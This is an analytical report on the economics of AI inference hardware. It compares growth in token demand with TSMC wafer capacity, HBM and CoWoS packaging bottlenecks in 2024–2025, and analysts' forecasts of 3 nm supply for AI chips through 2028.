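In the worked example, serving 5 billion tokens a second with 100 billion active parameters takes about 760,000 B200s at 30% utilisation and 7.6 million at 3%. The 3.4 million Blackwell chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the whole stock was equal to about 8.5 million of them. Serving the world's tokens therefore took about 9% of that stock at 30% utilisation, or about 90% at 3%. No public figure narrows that range much, but the true share is probably well inside it, because training and research also need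 chips, real fleets have peaks and idle machines, and the biggest commercial models may have far more than 100 billion active parameters.

| Assumption | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 3 to 30% | 10× |
| Tokens counted | all, or output only | 9× |
| Active parameters | 32 to 100 billion | 3× |
| Peak load over average | 1 to 2 | 2× |
| Power per chip | 2 to 3.6 kW | 1.8×, megawatts only |
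| Working dies | 50 to 85% | 1.7×, wafers only |

The Kimi rack shows that the top two rows overlap, so multiplying them would count part of the error twice. The physical quantities at the bottom matter least here, although chip industry analysts spend much of their time on them.

### Energy per token

Another approach starts from electricity instead of chips. Litowitz and colleagues use 0.0005 watt-hours per token, chosen from a measured range of 0.0001 to 0.002 for output tokens. The worked example gives the same figure at about 5% utilisation. At 2 kilowatts per chip, Epoch AI's Kimi rack uses 0.0001 watt-hours per output token, the bottom of the range, or about a ninth of that per token if input tokens are counted too.

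They then divide 326 terawatt-hours, a high forecast for US AI electricity use in 2028, by the energy per token. This gives 6.5 × 10¹⁷ tokens a year, or 225,000 a day for every person on Earth. That looks like an 1,800-fold surplus over their estimate of demand in mid-2024, which was 125 tokens per person per day.

The figure of 125 tokens per person per day is fairly reasonable for its date. Google's volume in spring 2024 came to about 40, and OpenAI's output that February to another 16. The rest of the industry, plus OpenAI's input, could plausibly make up the difference. But the figure was badly out of date by the time the paper appeared in March 2026. Exponential View's estimate works out at 55,000 tokens per person per day, 440 times as much, which reduces the surplus to about fourfold. If demand keeps growing three- to sevenfold a year, it would use up that surplus in 9 to 15 months,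 well before 2028. Litowitz and colleagues cite larger volumes for 2025 but don't use them in the balance sheet.

The paper also holds efficiency at its 2024 level, which it calls deliberately conservative. At 0.0005 watt-hours per token, the world's volume would need 80 terawatt-hours a year. All AI work in the United States, including training, used 53 to 76 terawatt-hours in 2024. Electricity use has grown since then, but the average token in the published counts, which are mostly input tokens, probably now takes much less energy than the paper assumes. On the other hand, the paper's headline figure assigns all 326 terawatt-hours to inference, although the paper estimates that training takes 30 to 40%.

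### The October 2025 exchange

The steep rise in tokens puzzled at least one analyst who follows TSMC. On the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), on October 16, Wei said explosive growth in token volume meant more computation and so more demand for leading-edge silicon. TSMC was then forecasting that revenue from AI accelerators would grow in the mid-40s percent a year from 2024 to 2029. Wei said the outlook was now a little better than that and promised an update in the new year.

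Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs compared this with a forecast by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of $3 trillion to $4 trillion in AI infrastructure by 2030. That forecast also implied growth of about 40% a year from about $600 billion in 2025. Lu asked what TSMC expected for tokens.

Wei didn't give a number. He repeated the mid-40s figure, said it matched major customers' forecasts, and said the number of tokens was increasing exponentially "almost every three months." He said this growth was why TSMC was comfortable that demand was real.

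Lu again said that the gap would widen every year if tokens were growing so much faster than TSMC's AI revenue, and asked how the industry would solve this and whether it was a major problem.

Wei agreed that token growth was "much, much higher" than the growth TSMC forecast for itself. But he said that TSMC's technology kept improving, that customers who moved from one node to the next could handle many more tokens, and that those customers were also improving the performance of their own products. Lu asked whether new nodes and design changes could together meet the exponential growth in tokens, and Wei said they could.

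### What has to improve, and by how much

Wei's answer makes a claim that can be written as a formula:

- token growth = growth in wafer spending × growth in tokens per dollar of wafers

If spending grows 1.45-fold a year and tokens grow fivefold, tokens per wafer dollar must grow 3.4-fold a year, or about 140-fold over four years. Even if TSMC's AI revenue grew 60% a year, tokens per wafer dollar would still have to grow 3.1-fold a year.

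The formula uses TSMC's AI revenue as a rough proxy for the machines that serve tokens. Some of the chips go to training, and if TSMC raises its prices, revenue grows faster than the number of wafers. Token output also depends on all the chips installed, including those from earlier years, and that stock can grow faster than sales for a while after a boom.

New nodes can't provide anything like a factor of three. The step from N2 to A14 brings only the modest gains in speed and density given earlier. If the price of a wafer rises by about 14%, as Epoch AI estimates it did between 5 and 3 nm, the customer gets roughly 20% more computing per dollar from a full generation.

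Design has contributed far more than new process nodes. In *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, 龙 reports an interview in which Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, put the gain from Nvidia's Hopper chips to its Blackwell chips at about 30-fold in the best deployments. Both generations use the N5 family, so almost none of that gain came from a new node. A B200 has two large dies and an H100 has one, so the gain per die is nearer 15-fold. The generations are about two years apart, which makes the gain per die almost fourfold a year, but only in the most favourable setup.

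Estimates that cover all chips sold are lower. Josh You found, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the world's total stock tripled in 2025. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) measured capacity for agents' work separately and found that it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. That result uses an index introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). The index adds memory and the links between chips to the usual measure of arithmetic speed, because memory and links limit long conversations and chip designers have been improving both.

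In May, Epoch AI had instead estimated that capacity at a fixed model size was growing 3.4-fold a year, with almost no difference between short and long prompts. The newer method probably describes agents better, but it covers only one year.

The table compares token growth with both of Li's figures. The last two columns show how much improvement must come from sources other than new hardware.

| Token growth per year | Tokens per wafer dollar, at 45% revenue growth | Gap if capacity grows 4.6× | Gap if capacity grows 2.6× |
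|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1× | none | 1.2× |
| 5× | 3.4× | 1.1× | 1.9× |
| 7× | 4.8× | 1.5× | 2.7× |
| 10× | 6.9× | 2.2× | 3.8× |

Wei was therefore partly right. Better chips, and more of them, can keep up with the slower-growing token series and nearly keep up with fivefold growth. If tokens grow as fast as Google's total, or at the roughly tenfold rate that Epoch AI assumed in May, more efficient models and software have to make up the difference.

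They have plenty of ways to do it. Going from 100 billion active parameters to Kimi's 32 billion cuts the arithmetic by two-thirds. In the 50-step agent task described earlier, perfect caching would cut the input processed from scratch by 96%. Caching also explains some of the gap that worried Lu. If agents multiply the token count by rereading cached text, tokens can grow much faster than chips without any breakthrough, because many of the extra tokens need little computation.

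Most of these savings work only once. An operator that already caches nearly everything can't do it again next year, so closing even a twofold gap every year requires a new saving each time. Patel said most of the efficiency gains of the last three years came from the models, but he thinks the big gains come from designing the chip, the software and the model together. A twofold gain in each of these three layers gives eightfold if engineers work on them separately and, in his view, up to 100-fold if they work on them jointly. He didn't explain how he arrived at 100. His example was DeepSeek, whose models fit Nvidia's Hopper chips so closely that they run poorly on Google's TPUs. By that account, the number of tokens a chip can produce depends partly on whose model it is running.

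### The price of a given capability

Prices have fallen much faster than hardware has improved. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

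They put this at six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing power. The comparison only makes sense if the rates compound, which means computing itself got about 1.5 times cheaper a year. The remaining eight- or ninefold annual drop has to come from smaller and better-trained models, better software and thinner profit margins.

Estimates vary widely with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found declines of 10- to 1,000-fold a year and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but 3.2-fold on a harder one. Patel's figure from InferenceX is about 60-fold. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the software company CatalystNeuro, puts the decline at about 30-fold in the year to August 2026. Part of the spread comes from the age of the capability. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year just after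 a performance level first appears, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

Putting 13 into the wafer formula would be a mistake. The benchmark price is per question, so it falls when a model answers in fewer tokens, even if each token takes as much work as before. It also falls when a seller accepts a lower margin, which frees no chips. And it applies to users who are satisfied with last year's ability. A programmer who always uses the newest model may pay about the same per token each year and need just as much hardware per token.

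### Whether cheaper tokens mean fewer chips

A provider that halves the number of chips it needs to serve each token will need fewer chips in total only if its customers use less than twice as many tokens. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased England's use of coal, because they made coal worth burning in industries that had never used it. Litowitz and colleagues argue that AI works the same way. They point to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model at about a tenth of the usual cost and, by their account, demand exploded. They don't measure how much of that growth the lower price caused.

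Spending figures are better evidence. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. On an annual basis, that is about 90 times its 2023 spending, even though the price of any given capability fell sharply over the same period. Customers also kept hitting usage limits. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their allowances faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI had begun to close its video service, Sora, while four million developers a week were using its coding assistant. If efficiency reduced the overall need for chips, the leading companies should have had spare capacity.

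All of this evidence is hard to interpret because the models got better at the same time as they got cheaper. People may have used more tokens because agents had become able to fix their software, and they might have done so even if prices had stayed the same. Isolating the rebound would require cutting the price of an unchanged model for some users and comparing them with a group that still paid the old price.

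The argument that efficiency lowers demand compares token growth with falling prices. Most token series are growing three- to sevenfold a year, while the price of a fixed capability falls about 13-fold. If everyone had kept using models at last year's level of capability, the total bill would have shrunk to between a quarter and a half of what it was. The comparison is inexact because one measure counts tokens and the other questions, but it is hard to dispute that efficiency is outpacing growth in existing uses. Epoch AI similarly says that efficiency increases demand for large models by improving what they can do, but reduces it by letting smaller models take over work that used to need a large one.

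The growth in demand for chips must then come from people moving to more capable models and longer tasks, and that could stop. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, called the situation in mid-2026 "transitory". He thought the shortage came from sudden success in just one use, software development, while a trillion dollars or more of datacentre investment was on its way and inference was quickly becoming more efficient. Patel expects the shortage never to end, because he thinks each new model opens up valuable work faster than anyone can add computing power.

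Epoch AI estimated software engineers' potential demand by applying the token use of staff at Meta and Apple to every engineer who uses AI daily. The result was between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With the longest prompts, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate about 500 million a second. Most employers don't give their engineers $300 of tokens a day, as Apple reportedly allows some of its own, but with generous budgets this one profession could have used the entire Blackwell fleet.

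The two effects also work at different speeds. A better serving program or a smaller model can take only weeks to free capacity on installed chips, while new uses spread only as fast as companies change the way they work. If a large saving came first, operators could have idle machines for a year or two and cut their orders, even if Jevons turned out to be right in the end. Meanwhile, a fab that TSMC had begun based on earlier forecasts would still be under construction.

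## Supply-chain accounts of AI chip production in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's AI Chip Components dataset, released in May 2026, starts from the chips that companies sold in 2024 and 2025, whereas the estimates so far start from token demand. It estimates how much of the world's advanced logic, HBM and CoWoS packaging went to four chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) in each quarter of those two years. If these companies were already using nearly all of the world's supply of one part, they couldn't have built many more accelerators, however many tokens people wanted.

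Very few of the numbers come directly from manufacturers. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, and memory makers only sometimes report HBM sales separately, so the dataset depends on a long chain of inferences.

### From chips sold to parts used

Epoch AI starts with its estimates of how many chips of each type the four designers sold per quarter, then estimates when the parts were made and packaged. For logic, it uses the ten-week lag given earlier. A quarter has 13 weeks, so the model assigns ten-thirteenths of the logic to the quarter before the sale and the rest to the quarter of the sale. For HBM and packaging, the lag is eight weeks, and the model uses a simpler split, with two-thirds in the earlier quarter and one-third in the later. If Nvidia sells 300,000 chips in the third quarter, the model assigns the logic for about 231,000 of them, and the HBM and packaging for 200,000,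 to the second quarter.

Sales figures miss chips that a company has built but not yet sold. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 showed $21.4 billion of inventory: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished products. Accountants value inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by taking the 70 to 80% of inventory that it attributes to GPUs and dividing by the estimated cost of each chip's parts. It assumes that 70% of the unfinished chips had reached packaging. Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold those companies' unfinished chips, so for these two companies the model extends the trend in 2025 production by one quarter.

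Export controls left another group of chips out of the sales figures. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, a chip it had been selling in China, after the US government restricted exports in April 2025. At the estimated cost of parts, that comes to between 600,000 and 700,000 chips. This matches independent reports, and the comparison is one of the few direct tests of the cost estimates. Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to Reuters, probably for Chinese customers. Each H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, so this stock held as much memory as 340,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

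The last step on the demand side is to multiply the number of chips by the parts in each. For logic, dividing the number of chips by the number of good chips per wafer gives the number of wafers needed, as in the earlier worked example.

### Estimating the world's supply

For logic, the supply estimate starts from TSMC's accounts. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company reported revenue of $33.7 billion for the quarter and said that 3 nm contributed 28% of its wafer revenue. Epoch AI puts 3 nm revenue at $8.01 billion, which implies total wafer revenue of about $28.6 billion. The other $5 billion presumably came from packaging, testing and similar work. Applying the 28% to the whole $33.7 billion would overstate the number of wafers by almost a fifth. The rest of the calculation is short:

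- $8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 per wafer = about 400,000 wafers from TSMC
- 400,000 ÷ 0.9, TSMC's assumed share of world capacity = about 445,000 wafers worldwide

The price per wafer is the least certain figure. Epoch AI uses a range of $17,000 to $22,000, which gives between 364,000 and 471,000 wafers from TSMC. It compared its central estimates with SemiAnalysis's counts for the same quarters. The last column of the table divides TSMC's 3 nm revenue by SemiAnalysis's count to show the average price at which that count would be correct.

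| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI, 3 nm wafers | SemiAnalysis, 3 nm wafers | Implied price per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's numbers are 4 to 13% higher, which it attributes to using a single price all year when the real average changes with the mix of customers and process versions. That seems right, and the implied prices suggest that $20,000 is a bit low. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because SemiAnalysis sells its foundry model and outsiders can't see whether it also starts from TSMC's revenue.

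Estimates of packaging supply rest on less evidence. Industry reports put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and Epoch AI assumes linear growth between the two. Using the midpoints, capacity averages about 54,000 wafers a month, or 645,000 for 2025. Factories add capacity in steps, so if most of the new lines started up in the autumn, supply in the spring was tighter than the model shows.

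HBM supply is measured in dollars because the best public figures are for market size. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the market at about $35 billion for 2025, and the company had earlier estimated $18 billion for 2024. To get quarterly figures, Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated market share. Because the measure is in dollars, a customer that pays more per gigabyte appears to take a larger share of the world's HBM than it actually does.

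### Packaging first, then memory

The four designers used an estimated 98% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83 and 86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC expanded capacity. Their share of high-bandwidth memory rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 85% in early 2025 and 97% by the fourth quarter. Epoch AI concludes that packaging was the main bottleneck at first and that memory replaced it during 2025.

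A high share doesn't prove a shortage. Almost nobody except AI chip designers buys HBM, so their share would be close to 100% even if the memory makers had a surplus. But there is plenty of other evidence that HBM was short. SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for 2025, and by December Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. Customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines, according to Epoch AI. TSMC said repeatedly that its CoWoS packaging was sold out through 2025.

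That last statement is hard to reconcile with a share of about 84%. Some of the remaining 16% went to designers outside the dataset, and some may have been new lines that weren't yet full. Nvidia's Hopper chips, Google's TPUs, Trainium and AMD's accelerators use the older version of CoWoS, CoWoS-S, while Blackwell needs the more complex CoWoS-L. According to industry reports, CoWoS-S inventory built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply. Blackwell could therefore have been short of packaging even after the overall figure fell.

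By the straight-line estimate, CoWoS capacity grew by almost a fifth between the first and second quarters of 2025, but the four designers used about the same number of wafers in both. The pressure on capacity therefore eased partly because their use stopped growing for a quarter. The H20 ban probably contributed to this pause. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished most of the unsold H20s between January and April, so much of their packaging would have taken place in the months when capacity was tightest on record. If that's right, Nvidia used a good deal of the industry's scarcest capacity on chips it couldn't sell.

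Epoch AI calls its estimate for the first quarter of 2025 fragile. It runs its model thousands of times with different prices, yields and lags, and in many runs the four designers use more packaging than existed. The fourth-quarter HBM figure is also sensitive to assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that half of Nvidia's GPU raw materials were HBM and that Nvidia bought 70% of that stockpile during the quarter. Those assumptions account for about $1 billion of a quarterly market of $11.2 billion, or 9 of the figure's 97 percentage points. The annual totals depend less on such choices. For all of 2025, Epoch AI puts the chance that estimated use exceeds supply at about 5% for HBM and near zero for CoWoS.

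In the last quarter of 2024, more than a third of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, went to none of the four designers. Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US export controls on HBM took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them 7 million stacks in December. Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, so they could account for at least half of the $2.65 billion. When the controls took effect, the share of HBM not assigned to the four designers fell to 15%.

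The controls freed HBM for American designers just as their chips began to use much more of it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes and the B300 has 288. Nvidia's spending on HBM rose from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion in a year, and its share of the market rose from 46% to 69%. The market research firm TrendForce separately put Nvidia's 2025 share at 68%.

| Component | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 | Four designers' share of supply, 2025 | Extra they could get by taking all of it |
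|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | about 10% | 900% |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | about 87% | 15% |
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | about 90% | 11% |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | not estimated | not estimated |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | | |

Spending on components rose by $30 billion, and HBM accounted for nearly $20 billion of that. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the cost of parts at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Setting every cost to the extreme of its range puts the later share between 54% and 73%, so memory is the largest cost even at the low end. These totals cover only the accelerators, not servers, networking, cooling or buildings.

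### Why Epoch AI has two figures for packaging

In an earlier annual model by Epoch AI, the four designers took over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. The quarterly dataset gives 87% for the year, weighting each quarter's share by its capacity. The May announcement gives a lower figure, 80 to 85%, because it covers only the period after the easing, while the annual average includes the very tight first quarter.

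The difference between 87% and "over 90%" comes at least partly from the choice of months. The annual model started from chips sold in 2025, so it compared them with the packaging available from about November 2024 to November 2025. Because TSMC was expanding quickly, this earlier window had less capacity, at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers compared with about 645,000 for the calendar year. Dividing the newer model's packaging use by the annual model's supply gives 90 to 97%. That is enough to account for the gap, but the two models also treat inventory differently, which may also contribute.

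The estimates for logic differ in the same way. The annual model used a 16-week lag, which moved its window back to September 2024 and reduced the supply to between 3.2 and 3.5 million wafers. The newer estimates add up to 3.8 million for 2025. Ten percent of that newer total is 11 to 12% of the older model's supply, and the older model reported about 12%. The May announcement gives 11% for both years, while the methodology gives 7.1% for 2024 and about 10% for 2025. Differences of this size would matter for packaging, where a few percentage points separate a tight market from a full one, but not for logic.

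### Why logic was a softer limit

Most advanced logic wafers in 2025 went into products other than AI accelerators. Chiam and colleagues describe how Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel all used 3 nm for phone and PC processors, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined. The AI designers had a tenth of the supply, and doubling that would have required other customers to give up about 11% of their wafers. The designers couldn't have doubled their packaging or HBM at any price, because almost no other customers had any to give up.

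AI chip designers could also afford to pay more for wafers. Logic made up only about 13% of the cost of an accelerator's parts, so doubling the price of logic wafers would have raised that cost by about 13%. Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint because AI chip designers could expand by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new factories. It notes that the factories were still busy, so more wafers for AI would have left fewer for other customers.

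TSMC doesn't auction its capacity. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told analysts in January 2026 that pricing would remain "strategic, not opportunistic." A chip designer that wants more wafers has to persuade TSMC to allocate them, often years ahead. TSMC can't quickly displace a phone maker with a long-standing order.

The wafer estimates also suggest that AI chip designers could expand in 2025 without other customers having to use fewer wafers. World output of 3 and 5 nm wafers rose from about 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. The AI designers' use roughly doubled, from 177,000 to 383,000, which took up only about 15% of the increase. Other customers' use grew by almost half. AI companies could plausibly outbid phone makers, but the data for these two years don't test that.

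TSMC's accounts allow a rough check on Epoch AI's 10% estimate. TSMC said AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its $122 billion revenue in 2025, or about $21 billion to $23 billion. Epoch AI's figures for logic and CoWoS total $15.3 billion, around 30% less. The difference could come from designers outside the dataset, higher prices for AI customers, or a broader definition of an accelerator. Even if all of it paid for advanced logic at ordinary prices, the AI share would be about 20%, twice Epoch AI's estimate but still far below the shares for packaging and memory.

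### Why HBM uses so many wafers

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in every computer and phone, and manufacturers can make it on much the same wafers as other DRAM. But a wafer of HBM yields far fewer bits. Micron gives a "trade ratio" of three to one between HBM and DDR5, the standard memory for PCs and servers, so a gigabyte of HBM uses as much wafer area as three gigabytes of DDR5.

HBM holds fewer bits per square millimetre than ordinary DRAM, partly because every die in a stack except the top one needs vertical connections through the silicon to carry power and data upward. These connections take up space that could have held memory. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) find in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that SK Hynix's DDR4 stores 85% more bits per square millimetre than its HBM3.

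Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad bond can ruin every die in the stack. If each bond between layers works 99% of the time, 92% of stacks with eight memory dies work, but only 89% of those with twelve and 85% of those with sixteen. Patel and colleagues think losses on the wafer, before stacking, are the bigger problem, partly because it is hard to deliver enough power to the upper layers.

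HBM's larger dies and lower yields multiply together, but published figures put the combined effect below three times DDR5's wafer area per bit. I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* reports TrendForce's 2024 figures, in which HBM dies are 35 to 45% larger than DDR5 dies of the same capacity and yields are 20 to 30% lower. Together, these imply about 1.9 times the wafer area per bit. Using SK Hynix's density gap instead of TrendForce's die sizes gives about 2.5 times.

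TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) gives a more recent estimate that is close to that. It puts HBM at 18% of the three big suppliers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025 but only 8% of DRAM bits, so a bit of HBM took about 2.5 times as much wafer as the average bit of other DRAM. TrendForce's forecasts for the end of 2027, 30% of wafers and 13% of bits, imply a ratio of 2.9. The average includes older and less dense memory than DDR5, which would make the ratio lower than Micron's. About three is a fair round number, but Chiam and colleagues expect nearly four with HBM4, the generation that Nvidia's Rubin uses, and more after that.

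A wafer yields about a third as much memory when used for HBM instead of DDR5, so a memory maker that moves a tenth of its wafers from DDR5 to HBM cuts its total memory output by nearly 7%. The lower supply affects phone and PC makers, partly through higher memory prices in 2026.

AI had no other buyers left to displace in finished HBM, but more than 80% of DRAM wafers were still going to ordinary memory at the end of 2025, so AI had almost as much room to expand in DRAM wafers as it did in logic. Converting that capacity was slow because a DRAM line needs extra etching, plating and bonding tools before it can make HBM. Patel and colleagues describe the tools for the vertical connections as the main bottleneck. HBM also takes more than two quarters from starting a wafer to final packaging, so even a line with the right tools can't respond quickly to demand.

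A memory maker that doesn't want to cut ordinary DRAM production has to build more factory space, which takes even longer. Micron was spending about $20 billion in its 2026 financial year and had brought forward its first new factory in Idaho, but didn't expect wafers from it until mid-2027.

### What the dataset leaves out

The number of chips sold is an estimate, and it can be badly wrong for companies that make chips for their own use. In March 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after replacing guesses based on one large Amazon project with figures that Amazon had disclosed. Amazon's share of HBM is about 6% on the lower count but would be nearer 11% on the higher one, in which case almost all of the HBM supply for the whole year would appear to have been used.

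Prices, yields and chip layouts are also assumptions, drawn from analysts and press reports. Epoch AI's packaging figures agree well with outside estimates for Nvidia and AMD, but less well for Google. JP Morgan estimates 96,000 CoWoS wafers for Google's partner Broadcom in 2025, compared with 81,000 in the dataset, though its number may include chips that Broadcom makes for Meta. Some of these comparisons are not fully independent, because the website SemiWiki supplied both the model's capacity figures and some of the shares used to check it.

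The dataset covers only four designers. It excludes accelerators from Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and Huawei, as well as the CPUs and networking chips used alongside accelerators in datacentres. Many of these excluded chips use advanced logic but no HBM. Including them would raise AI's share of logic more than its share of memory, so the gap between the two shares was probably somewhat smaller than 10% against 90%.

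In late November 2026, the latest data in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* were still from the fourth quarter of 2025. Nvidia's main chips that quarter used the 5 nm family, so they were not competing with phones and PCs for the newest capacity. The data miss the change in 2026, when Nvidia and Amazon joined Google and AMD on 3 nm and logic capacity became a much tighter limit on production.

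## Analysts' models of advanced chip capacity, 2026 to 2028

In 2025 AI chip designers ran short of packaging and memory, while most advanced logic wafers still went to phones and PCs. SemiAnalysis expected logic to become the tighter limit in 2026. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described wafers from TSMC's 3 nm (N3) process as one of the biggest constraints on AI computing, possibly the biggest. Their figures come from two models that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, one of foundries and one of accelerators.

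### Nearly every AI chip on one node

TSMC has sold N3 wafers since 2023, at first mainly for phones and PCs. The first version had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered. N3E, a cheaper version that needs far fewer EUV layers, attracted more customers. By 2026 all the main AI chip designers were using N3 or moving to it.

| Designer | Chips that use N3 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin accelerator, Vera CPU, NVLink 6 switch |
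| Google | TPU v7, in production since 2025, and TPU v8 |
| Amazon | Trainium3, with wafers starting in early 2026 |
| AMD | MI350X and parts of the MI400, whose compute dies use N2 |
| Meta | MTIA, in much smaller numbers |

Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, counting accelerators, the CPUs that run beside them and networking chips. Phones and other CPUs would take most of the rest. For 2027 they estimated AI's share at 86%, partly because phone makers already planned to move to N2.

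These shares came without a figure for total N3 output, but SemiAnalysis counted 385,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. Four quarters at that rate would make 1.54 million, and AI's 60% share would be about 900,000. If total output stayed flat in 2027, the rise from 60 to 86% would still give AI 43% more wafers. AI designers couldn't repeat that gain by taking more share, because the remaining 14% of output would give them only another 16%.

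Phone makers may also find capacity scarce at N2, TSMC's 2nm node. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that 3nm and 2nm capacity was still short.

TSMC is already making as many N3 wafers as it can. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 utilisation to pass 100% in the second half of 2026. Utilisation is measured against the factory's rated capacity, which TSMC can exceed by sending wafers to other fabs for certain layers to free time on the N3 lines.

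TSMC can't quickly install many more machines because it lacks cleanroom space, the dust-free floor on which they stand. New fabs take years to build, so the analysts thought TSMC would be unable to meet demand for the next two years. It can gain a little capacity by converting older lines, but a fab it hadn't started by early 2026 won't produce wafers in 2027. Customers can change their orders much faster than that, which makes the analysts' supply forecast more reliable than their demand forecast.

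The AI designers also compete with each other for N3. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, explained how Nvidia secured more capacity than its rivals. Dwarkesh Patel, citing SemiAnalysis's numbers, put Nvidia's share of N3 capacity in 2027 at around 70% or more. If AI as a whole takes 86%, that leaves about 16% for Google, Amazon, AMD and the others.

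Patel says Nvidia committed early to non-cancellable orders, while Google asked for more capacity late, after its own AI products took off, and TSMC could offer only 5 to 10% extra for 2026. He called the Google story a "narrative I've spun myself" from data on wafer orders and datacentres. He also thinks TSMC prefers to give wafers to CPUs because it sees that business as steadier. The split of capacity has kept changing. By September, according to Chen, Amazon had won more 3 nm capacity for its AI chips.

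### Wafers taken from phones

If phone sales fall, TSMC can give some of the phone makers' N3 wafers to AI. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had placed orders that assumed slight growth in 2026. But memory prices were pushing up the cost of phones, and Chiam and colleagues saw signs that sales would instead fall by more than 10%. They calculated how many extra accelerators TSMC could make from part of the 437,000 N3 wafers planned for phones that year. The two columns of extra chips are alternatives, because the same wafers could be used for either chip.

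| Phone wafers moved | Number of wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Rubins per wafer | Extra TPU v7s | TPUs per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | about 0.1 million | 4.6 | about 0.3 million | 14 |
| 25% | 109,250 | about 0.7 million | 6.4 | about 1.5 million | 14 |

The two Rubin ratios differ only because of rounding. At 6.4 per wafer, the smaller case gives 140,000 GPUs, which rounds to 0.1 million.

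Six Rubins per wafer is surprisingly few. In the earlier worked example, a wafer held 60 large dies and yielded about 20 good two-die chips. It would still yield 14 if only half the dies worked. More than three-quarters of the dies would have to fail for faulty dies alone to reduce the number of chips to 6.4.

Chiam and colleagues don't explain the conversion. They may have included the other N3 chips that a Rubin system needs, such as its CPUs and switches. Another figure from the same firm supports this. Patel said a gigawatt of datacentre capacity with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3 nm wafers. At 2 to 3.6 kilowatts per GPU, the range used earlier, a gigawatt powers 278,000 to 500,000 GPUs, or 5 to 9 per wafer. About 2.8 kilowatts per GPU would match the 6.4 in the table.

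Other chips are probably only part of the explanation. At 20 good GPUs per wafer, the GPUs would account for only a third of the system's N3 silicon, which seems low. If Rubin's early yields were near 50%, the GPUs' share would be closer to half. Some of the GPUs might also be left out of the 2026 count because TSMC would start their wafers too late in the year, but this wouldn't affect the figure per gigawatt.

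At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the 109,250 wafers would be enough for about 2 gigawatts. Patel expected the United States alone to add roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, so the extreme case would add only about a tenth to that. The 5% case would add 0.4 gigawatts.

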